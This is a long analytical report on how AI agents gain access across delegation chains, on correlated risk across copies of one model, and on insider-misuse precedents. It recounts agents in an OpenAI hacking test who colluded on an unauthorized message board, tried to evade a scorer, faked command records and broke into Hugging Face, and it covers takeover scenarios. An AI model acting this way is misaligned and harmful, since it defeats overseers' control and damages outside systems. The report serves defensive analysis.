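Capabilities would help less here than they would have helped Tymshare. The compiler's programmers knew which authority each write should use, so they could specify it in the code. A language model chooses its tools and what to use them for while it runs, so instructions hidden in a document can lead it to use its own capability on an outsider's behalf. Capabilities would still limit the damage, because the agent could affect only resources for which it held one.

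### Counting what an agent can reach

To find an agent's effective access, draw a graph with an arrow from one program to another whenever the first can get the second to act or can act in its place. There are three main reasons to draw an arrow:

- **Delegation.** An agent can assign a task to another agent.
- **Triggers.** An agent's action starts another program automatically, as merging code can start a build.
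- **Discoverable credentials.** An agent can find a key that lets it act as another program.

The agent's effective access is everything it can change directly, plus everything that can be changed by any program it can reach by following the arrows. If D(v) is the set of resources that program v can change directly, and R(a) is the set of programs reachable from agent a, including a itself, then the effective access E(a) is the union of D(v) over every v in R(a). Transitive privilege is the part of E(a) outside D(a).

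Suppose a software company has 40 separate resources. A ticket agent that reads customers' complaints can change two of these resources, a coding agent can change eight, a build runner 12, and a deployment service 18. The ticket agent assigns bugs to the coding agent. The coding agent's finished code starts the build runner, which then starts the deployment service. The company can require a person to approve any of the three handoffs.

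| Where a person must approve | Ticket agent's reach | Coding agent's reach | Build runner's reach | Deployment service's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 | 38 | 30 | 18 |
| Between ticket agent and coding agent | 2 | 38 | 30 | 18 |
| Between coding agent and build runner | 10 | 8 | 30 | 18 |
| Between build runner and deployment service | 22 | 20 | 12 | 18 |

The ticket agent has the fewest permissions but, with no approvals, the widest reach. Requiring approval between the coding agent and the build runner cuts the ticket agent's reach to 10 and gives the lowest total reach across the four programs. But if the company worries mostly about the ticket agent, because outsiders write the text it reads, approval at the first handoff is better. A person would then have to read every task that the ticket agent assigns.

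The figure of 40 is an upper bound, since the ticket agent can't directly order the deployment service to delete a database. It would have to get the coding agent to write harmful code, and that code would have to pass any tests. If each of the three handoffs had a 50% chance of letting a harmful change through, one attempt in eight would reach production.

An approval step also protects only the route it is on. Suppose a person must approve the handoff between the coding agent and the build runner, which limits the ticket agent's reach to 10. If the build runner writes its token to a log that the ticket agent can read, the ticket agent's reach goes back up to 40, even though nobody has changed its permissions. Something similar happened to Cline, whose bug-sorting bot gave an outsider a route to the token for publishing its software.

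Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, use the term "Cross-System Privilege Accumulation" for this situation, in which a person approved each permission but nobody approved the total. They cite the security company Veza's finding that one in 20 machine identities at AWS has full administrator rights. If an agent could reach 20 identities picked at random, it would have a 64% chance of reaching at least one with those rights. The identities an agent can reach in practice aren't random, and most of the identities Veza counted probably belong to ordinary programs rather than agents. Still, an agent may not need a very long chain of identities to reach one with powerful permissions.

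### What theory can predict

Following the arrows in a fixed graph is easy, even for a large company. But programs change the graph as they run by creating accounts, starting new agents and granting permissions. An organization wants to know in advance whether any series of permitted steps could give an agent a right it should never have.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The paper models a system as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might act on. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. Commands change the table. One might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it, while others create or remove rows and columns. The system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that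 right in a cell that lacked it.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each row stands for one cell of the program's memory, and ownership links the rows in order. Rights represent the symbols in memory and the program's current state, and each command carries out one step of the program. Harrison and colleagues arrange the commands so that a certain right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will reach that state, so none can determine in every case whether the right will leak.

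Harrison and colleagues point out that people can still prove a particular system safe. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always determine whether the system is safe, though it may take far too long to be useful. They also found a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, but such a system can't create a file and assign its owner in one command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns the main theorem. One is in a proof about the systems limited to one change per command.

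Another solution is to use simpler rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warn that even simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal security arguments often miss something. The take-grant model has only four rules. A program with a "take" right over another can take that program's rights, and a program with a "grant" right over another can grant that program its own rights. A program can also create new programs or objects, and remove rights it has over something. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes algorithms that determine whether a right can spread. Their running time is proportional to the size of the graph of programs, objects and rights, and they work even though programs can keep creating new programs.

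The model is too crude for many real policies. In it, a program that can grant rights to another can pass on any right it holds, whereas a company might want to allow this only during an emergency, or only for read access. But the model does suggest a sensible design principle for agents, that delegation rules should be simple enough for someone to calculate which permissions each agent could end up with. If a company lets a language model decide case by case which permissions to hand over, it loses most of that predictability.

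### Chains of logins

Companies had a version of this problem with human accounts. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. When an employee logs in to a computer, the computer receives proof that it may act for her. An intruder who controls that computer can use the proof to take over other machines where she is an administrator, then wait for more people to log in to those. The intruder doesn't need a flaw in the login system to do this. Dunagan and colleagues found that an intruder who controlled almost any machine in the organization could take over many others.

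Nobody had planned this, and each permission had probably seemed reasonable to the person who granted it. Some people had changed jobs and kept their old rights, and some administrators had given large groups access to a machine that only a few people used.

Heat-ray, software that Dunagan and colleagues built, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would do the most to break up the graph. It proposes these changes to an administrator and learns from her answers which kinds of change would stop people from doing their jobs. With a few hours of her time, Heat-ray found changes that would cut by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organization.

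The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary security practices can help a great deal, since people apparently didn't need most of the dangerous routes for their work. But it comes from a single organization, and the remaining 4% of machines could still be several thousand starting points.

A company would find it harder to draw the same graph for its AI agents. Dunagan and colleagues could collect logins, group memberships and administrator rights automatically. One agent can also influence another by writing text that the other reads, and a company is much less likely to have a record of which agents read each other's text. A complete graph would also be dangerous if an attacker obtained it. Dunagan and colleagues analyzed only one organization in detail because the data is "a map for how to compromise these machines".

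### An agent that started others

An agent can gain access through another agent in at least two ways. It can start a new agent that has fewer restrictions, or it can get an existing agent with more permissions to act for it.

In a documented case on Anthropic's computing cluster, an agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. No agent had to deceive another. Carefully restricting the first agent might not have prevented a problem, because the restrictions didn't carry over to the agents it started.

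Evidence is thinner for the second, the risk that an agent with few privileges will coerce one with more. Kurtz and Krawiecka rate its severity "critical", but they justify the rating with two surveys of security research rather than an incident at a named company. Such incidents may also be hard to recognize afterwards. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, who runs security at the data-access company Immuta, points out that a log may record only that a service account opened sensitive data. An investigator couldn't tell from that who had authorized the access or why.

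### The chatbot's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records. In August 2025, somebody stole the tokens for these connections from Salesloft, Drift's owner, and used them to copy large amounts of data. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

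Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18 in Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They say the thief didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's platform, and they believe the main aim was to harvest credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customer records can contain such secrets because, for example, someone pasted a password into a support request. A chatbot's token could therefore lead to a company's cloud account, even though nobody had given the chatbot access to that account.

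Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, notes that Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't tell them that somebody had already stolen tokens. The omission matters because revoking Drift's tokens doesn't cancel an AWS key that the thief has already found, so each customer has to find and replace its own exposed keys.

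Narrow permissions did limit part of the damage. The thief also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the tokens gave access only to accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not to any other account at the same company.

The thief used the chatbot's tokens directly and didn't need to fool the chatbot. The case is therefore good evidence of how far an AI product's access can extend, but it provides no evidence of how an agent would behave with that access. A hostile agent holding the same tokens could have started the same search without first stealing anything.

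### Four defenses in a small experiment

Goel tested some simple defenses on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent could read and write files, run commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran each scenario ten times with a defense and ten times without.

| What went wrong | Defense | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used a more powerful tool than the task needed | A shorter list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
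| The agent obeyed instructions hidden in a file | Filtering the file's contents | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The agent exposed secrets stored in its environment | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A pipeline script leaked secrets | Checking scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Defenses that restricted the agent or checked what it was about to run worked much better than the one that filtered what it read. Goel explains that hidden instructions are hard to tell apart from text the agent needs for its task. Filtering was also by far the slowest defense, adding about 54 minutes to the measured running time. Shortening the list of tools reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 70% to 60%.

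With only ten runs, a defense that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing every one. Goel also designed the scenarios to show the risks and assumed that agents are "benign but fallible", so the results provide little evidence about an agent that is deliberately looking for a way around its limits.

### What the larger remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to let an agent pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs. Scott recommends this, with permissions that expire when the task ends. In the 40-resource example, suppose a bug fix needs one resource each from the coding agent, the build runner and the deployment service. Restricting each program to the resource it needs for that fix would cut the ticket agent's reach from 40 resources to five. But someone has to work out which resources each bug requires before it is fixed, and a wrong guess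 stops the work.

A stricter version lets an agent pass on only permissions it already has. This is easier to enforce, but the ticket agent could hand over access only to its own two resources, and the coding agent couldn't fix any bugs. The same rule would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its statistics, since customers had no right to write to the statistics file. A deputy is useful largely because it can do things that the person asking can't, so companies will often have a good reason to break this rule.

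Companies can also make each token identify both the user and the agent. When an employee asks an agent for a file, the agent exchanges her token for a new one showing that it is acting for her, and the file store can refuse if she isn't allowed to read the file herself. Microsoft's network agents worked roughly this way. This approach would stop the developer in Goel's example from using the company's assistant to read forbidden code, and would leave investigators a much better record. Goel lists the drawbacks as extra infrastructure for managing tokens, awkward workflows when permissions are narrow, and less autonomy than an agent with a long-lived account.

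This works only if every program in the chain preserves the names. A build runner that uses its own credentials breaks the chain, and so does a shared key. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an Entro Labs finding that 45.6% of teams rely on shared API keys for authentication between agents. They also discuss Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, published in April 2025, which lets agents at different companies find each other and hand over tasks. They think these handoffs carry real access but lack cryptographically verifiable records, and they describe a model that would record each handoff separately. Even with a perfect record, if an employee's agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, its token will correctly name the employee, who never asked for the action.

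Separating untrusted text from privileged actions deals with that problem. One agent reads the customer's complaint and has no other access. It passes a category and a severity rating to a privileged agent, which acts on them without seeing the complaint. With 20 categories and five severity ratings, an attacker who controlled the first agent could send only 100 different messages, none of which could be an instruction to delete a database. But this removes the details that make a complaint useful. A coding agent would receive only "billing error, severity four", and not the fact that the website charges for an extra day when a customer returns a car at midnight. Companies can therefore use strict separation much more easily for routine requests, such as resetting a password, than for fixing bugs.

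A person can supply the missing details by reading the complaint and writing the task, or by approving what the agent proposes. Goel rates human approval highest for security and lowest for autonomy, and warns that people tire of it. Based on the table of reach, it seems better to require approval at the one or two handoffs where it would remove the most access than to require it for every action.

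### Confused or cooperative

An outsider who hijacks one agent usually has to trick the others, because they presumably still serve their operators' interests. A misaligned agent might instead find another agent willing to help, and in many cases it would need neither trickery nor help. The build runner and the deployment service, for example, are ordinary programs that carry out any valid request, so a misaligned coding agent could use both. A misaligned ticket agent would have to trick the coding agent or get its cooperation.

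In Snyder's version of the take-grant model, rights can spread by sharing, when everyone cooperates, or by theft, when no original owner of a right agrees to grant it. An owner may still be duped into helping with a theft in another way. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of participants who would have to act for a right to spread. A company could do a similar calculation for its most important systems to find out how many agents would have to go wrong together before one of them gained control. Two copies of the same model might count as one participant if they had the same aims.

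Several of the remedies assume an honest deputy. Capabilities help a program keep track of which master's authority it is using, but an agent that wants to help an attacker isn't confused about that. Filtering out hidden instructions doesn't stop an agent that would help without them. Separation would still limit what two agents could tell each other, but if they already had the same aims, one message out of 100 might be enough. Narrow tokens and human approval are better protection here because they don't depend on the deputy's intentions.

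Harrison and colleagues faced a similar issue when defining a leak. An owner can always give a right away, so almost every system would fail a test that included the owner. They suggest removing the owner from the table before testing, along with anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on. For a company with AI agents, the result depends heavily on which agents it removes. In the example, the ticket agent can reach two resources if the company trusts its coding agent and all 40 if it doesn't, even though the permissions are the same.

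## What it means that one model holds access at many organizations

Whether copies of one model count as one participant or several matters even more when the copies work for different organizations. Suppose 1,000 companies each give administrator rights to a copy of the same model. The copies could be counted as 1,000 separate insiders or as one insider with access to all 1,000 companies. A takeover through granted access would need many of these copies to act together, and Karnofsky stipulates in his scenario that they will.

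*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) addresses a similar question about a bank's agents, whose combined risk could be intolerable even if each agent looks acceptable alone. The answer depends on how closely the copies' failures are linked. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.001 chance of misusing their access in a given year. The expected number of misuses is one, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one misuse, but only about a one-in-ten-million chance of ten or more. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 copies misuse their access together and a 99.9% chance that none do.

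The table adds two cases in between. In both, several models each serve an equal share of the companies, copies of the same model always behave alike, and different models behave independently.

| Number of models | Companies using each | Chance of any misuse | Chance that all 1,000 companies suffer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.2% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | Practically zero |
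| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |

An economy can recover from one rogue administrator a year but might not recover from a thousand on the same day. Correlation between the copies' misuse is therefore dangerous even though it makes incidents rarer, and a little is enough. If a tenth of each copy's risk came from a cause that affected all of them, the chance of misuse at every company would be one in 10,000.

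Correlation also makes a good safety record less reassuring. If each copy had a 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, 1,000 independent copies would almost certainly cause at least one, so a year without incidents would be strong evidence that the risk was lower. If the copies were perfectly correlated, the same 1% risk would still leave a 99% chance of a year without incidents.

### Shared weights

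Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same tendencies, although they may act differently because they receive different inputs and choose their words partly at random. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization but leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judgments would. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same software, an applicant it misjudges may not get a job anywhere.

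Models from different developers make similar mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because the developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging three models' forecasts would cut the error variance by only about 13%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

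These correlations may exaggerate the problem. The models had apparently seen some of the answers in training, and some questions are hard for any model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the analyst compares them with. More importantly, models that misjudge the same election won't necessarily misuse their access in the same way. The research is good evidence that a second model may miss what the first one missed, but it gives little reason to think both would act against their operators.

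Better models may make this worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a finding that models agree more as they become more capable, which makes it harder to use one to supervise another. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so organizations could sometimes use a wider range of models without losing accuracy.

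### Shared updates and providers

A provider can change every copy of its model at once by updating it, and its customers may not have to do anything. The best precedent is a faulty update that CrowdStrike sent to customers of its security software on July 19, 2024. The software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but by then many computers couldn't start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

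Every customer had a good reason to give CrowdStrike privileged access. The outage shows how one company's mistake in shared software with that access can cause failures at thousands of organizations at once. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents could cooperate, because crashing a computer takes no planning, while a takeover would require different actions in different places.

An update to an AI model can be dangerous even if it contains no mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's perspective, points out that a new release can change the risk everywhere just by giving agents new capabilities. Overly broad permissions that were harmless with the old model could then become dangerous at many companies at once.

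*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions depend on a small number of cloud and model providers. Each model's share of privileged accounts would be a better measure of the danger than its provider's share of customer spending, because a company might spend far more on a customer-service chatbot than on the agent that runs its servers. The surveys of agents' access don't break that access down by model.

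*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives two reasons why failures might not spread so widely. Providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Backups are very useful in an outage, but one that is ready to take over immediately also needs credentials, so the company has two models that could misuse its systems. The company can reduce this risk by activating the backup's credentials only when it needs the backup.

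### Shared triggers

Copies of a model can also misbehave together because they encounter the same situation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that agents built on similar models may converge on the same strategy without communicating. The trigger could be a date, a news story, or malicious instructions on a web page that thousands of agents read. If a model had a hidden tendency to act against its operators once it believed it could succeed, a public event that led to that belief might set off many copies at once.

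In tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, impossible tasks were a shared trigger for agents to begin discussing their work on an unauthorized message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. The agents later coordinated deliberately, and their attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what many copies of a model can do together.

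### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But the agents shared Artifactory, a service that let them install software packages.

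*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents could see the names of any folders it created in Artifactory. It asked for help in a folder name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

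The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one, so they could have submitted the flag and passed.

The agents were surprisingly well organized. One agent with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often delegated parts of their work. Agents set up mailboxes, reserved shared equipment, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran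 another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scorer. On July 10, one of them found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next morning, the same agent created a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. Hundreds of agents stopped working on their other projects to help, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers) in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

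### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
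| Finding task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Two-thirds of the agents were interested in infrastructure or credentials. None of these interests amounts to a plan to take over the world, but they show that a narrow goal such as passing a test can lead agents to seek much wider access.

Few agents resisted. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused because it recognized the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. A company shouldn't count on one copy of a model to report the others.

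Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, worries in *Import AI 471* (2026) that AI systems are both better at coordinating than humans and much faster. The speed is hard to dispute, but the quality of these agents' coordination was mixed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or made confident predictions that were wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as failure modes, and all three occurred here. Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, though they think the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

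The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This weakens their investigation because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they say they can't rule out that it lied.

### From one test to a thousand companies

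The incident took place in one developer's test environment, with safeguards removed. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. That result is preliminary and comes from the company whose models did the damage, but deployed agents are probably much less likely to behave this way.

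The agents also hacked into Hugging Face, using exposed credentials and software flaws, rather than misusing access they had been given. The message board didn't require hacking, because agents could create folders with only the permission to install packages. When agents first used Artifactory to communicate, in May, they used credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. Very modest legitimate access was therefore enough for them to start coordinating.

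The biggest obstacle for copies of a model at 1,000 separate companies may be finding each other. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of those OpenAI launched. Yet almost all of those that had already been on the board for a few hours joined the attack. This suggests that isolation limited the attack's size much more than reluctance did, although the agents on the board mostly had impossible tasks, and so had the most reason to cheat.

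Deployed agents also have different instructions. The ExploitGym agents were all trying to fool the same scorer, so a discovery by one could help hundreds of others. A hospital's scheduling agent and a bank's coding agent have no such shared goal, unless the model has an aim of its own that it brings to every job. Some agents were willing to sacrifice their own tasks to help peers, which makes different instructions look like less of an obstacle, but those peers had very similar problems.

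Most companies' agents don't share anything like Artifactory either, but many can reach the same public websites, and in July some agents exchanged files through public Hugging Face datasets. A company can block this by letting its agents contact only approved addresses. It would have more trouble stopping coordination that needs no messages. If copies of a model reason in similar ways, each might be able to guess what the others would do and when. At least two of the ExploitGym agents appear to have invented mailboxes independently, and others understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Carrying out a secret plan at 1,000 companies without discussing it would be much harder.

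Using several providers would probably help too. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the research model's attack, so cooperation wasn't limited to copies of one model. But OpenAI built both models, so the incident provides no evidence about whether agents from rival developers would cooperate.

TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes the outcome these obstacles would have to prevent, in which AIs deployed in different roles jointly take control. It presents this as one of many possible scenarios and doesn't estimate its likelihood. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is more worried about a route through a single AI company. To her, the attack "feels like" more than half the way from the cheating AI models were known for six months earlier to a full takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company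 within six months, and could then recruit more capable models as the company develops them.

Cotra's halfway figure is an impression, and she acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. But the route she describes avoids most of the obstacles above. Agents inside one company share infrastructure and often have related tasks, so they may not need to coordinate with copies elsewhere until they control the systems that produce those copies.

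### Withdrawing a model everywhere

One advantage of having a single provider behind 1,000 agents is that it can also stop serving a dangerous model to all its customers at once. A company that discovers a rogue employee can't dismiss similar people at every other company. The provider can also investigate a problem at one customer and fix it for the rest. In the table's first row, a single decision could end the misuse at all 1,000 companies, which would take separate decisions if each company used a different model.

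Joint misbehavior should also be easier to notice. If each of 1,000 misbehaving copies had a 1% chance of being caught, someone would almost certainly catch at least one. But the July incident shows why detection may not be enough. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and restarted its tests. It didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

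Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted fairly quickly. It reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, although it found another version running on July 29. But only a few staff used this model. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt thousands of businesses that depend on it, so the provider would hesitate.

Withdrawing a model also stops it without undoing what it has done. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 19, before the shutdown, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had switched off only the first model, the second could still have used what the first left behind. Redwood Research argues that coordination among today's models could help later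 ones take over in this way, even if today's models care mostly about their immediate tasks.

A provider can't recall open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. It could rehearse withdrawing the models it does control, including how customers would cancel the agents' credentials and look for accounts the agents had created. It could also release each update to a few customers first. That would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error, since the computers crashed almost immediately. But it wouldn't catch a model that behaved well until something later triggered every copy to misbehave at once.

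## What human insiders have done with legitimate access

Employees and contractors misused legitimate access long before AI agents had any. In several cases, courts and investigators have established how much the offender managed to do with that access and what stopped them.

### One administrator and a city's network

In July 2008, San Francisco couldn't administer its computer network for 12 days because Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, was the only person who knew the passwords and refused to hand them over. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), which upheld his conviction, describes how he came to control the network without breaking into anything.

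Childs built the network, and at first his colleagues could administer it too. In spring 2007, one of them returned from another assignment to find new passwords, which Childs wouldn't share. Over the following year, Childs made himself very hard to replace:

- He kept the core devices' settings only in memory that goes blank when the power is cut. Anyone who restarted a device to reset its password would erase its settings.
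- He installed modems so that he could dial in from elsewhere without leaving a record.
- In the last two days before the city reassigned him, he disabled the sockets that engineers use as a last resort and restricted administration to one particular computer.

Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, learned in May 2007 that nobody else could administer the network. Tong didn't confront him, because he needed the project finished and feared that Childs would retaliate by doing less work. When Childs took a long leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened. When Tong asked for the passwords in early 2008, Childs refused.

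The city reassigned Childs on July 9, and he gave his managers false passwords. Police arrested him on July 12, and he gave the real ones to the mayor on July 21. The network kept running throughout, but nobody could repair or change it, and the city postponed electrical work at its data center for fear of erasing the settings. A court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to repay $1,485,791.

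Childs came closer than most insiders to meeting Karnofsky's requirements of persistence and resistance to removal. But he couldn't prevent his removal, because the city could have rebuilt the settings without him. An expert estimated that this would have cost $300,000, and it would also have disrupted services, perhaps for days. The case also supports Sabien's point about dependence. Tong knew about the problem for about nine months before he challenged Childs, largely because the city needed Childs to finish the network.

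### Access that outlived the job

Sudhish Ramesh resigned from Cisco in April 2018. Five months later, he entered the company's AWS cloud account and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) behind its WebEx Teams service. According to the Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network* (2020), more than 16,000 accounts went down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers over $1 million. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that he used his AWS key, so Cisco had probably never canceled it.

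Opexus, a company that hosts data for US government agencies, fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. It disabled Sohaib's account but left Muneeb's working, according to Information Age's *Double trouble*. The brothers deleted about 96 government databases. This took less than an hour according to an indictment cited in CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, but several hours according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man* (2026). Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, and a jury convicted Sohaib in May.

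Muneeb already had the access he needed to delete the databases, but he was less sure how to hide the deletions. Prosecutors say that one minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, according to The Record. Opexus helped its customers restore data. But Bloomberg reported that some agencies permanently lost several days of public-records requests and another lost a month of them, according to The Record.

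Davis Lu was a software developer at a company based in Ohio, which reduced his responsibilities and access in 2018. By August 2019, he had planted code that crashed its servers, along with a "kill switch" that would lock out other users if his account was disabled. The switch locked out thousands of users around the world when the company put him on leave that September. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025) reports that he named the switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". He received four years in prison.

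Lu set his attack to start when his account was canceled, which is how companies usually deal with a rogue insider. A coding agent could do the same, and would presumably give the trigger a less revealing name. Before removing an agent they distrust, operators should check the code it wrote for anything that depends on its account.

Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio controls at sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia. He left with knowledge of the system but no account on it. In early 2000, after the local council had turned him down for a job, he drove around the area with a laptop and a radio, sending false commands to the pumps. MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach* reports that 800,000 liters of raw sewage reached parks, rivers and a hotel, and that he temporarily shut an investigator out of the network.

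CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) classifies this as an insider attack, although Boden never worked for the council. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, more cautiously call him "a knowledgeable person". It is harder to take back what a person knows than to revoke their password. An AI agent's operator has some advantage because it can delete the agent's notes and memory files, but it can't easily remove anything the agent has passed to others.

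### A leak and a false volunteer

Edward Snowden was a contractor and system administrator at the National Security Agency, the US electronic surveillance agency. A 2016 review by the House intelligence committee says he began copying files in bulk in July 2012 and took about 1.5 million documents. Officials told The New York Times that he had used ordinary software that downloads web pages automatically. Newspapers published the first stories about the documents in June 2013, after he had left for Hong Kong.

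Snowden says he wanted the public to know about unlawful surveillance, and a US appeals court later ruled that one of the programs he exposed went beyond what the law allowed. Regardless of his motive, the NSA couldn't undo the disclosure. Canceling an account doesn't recover documents that have already been taken, and it wouldn't recover stolen model weights either.

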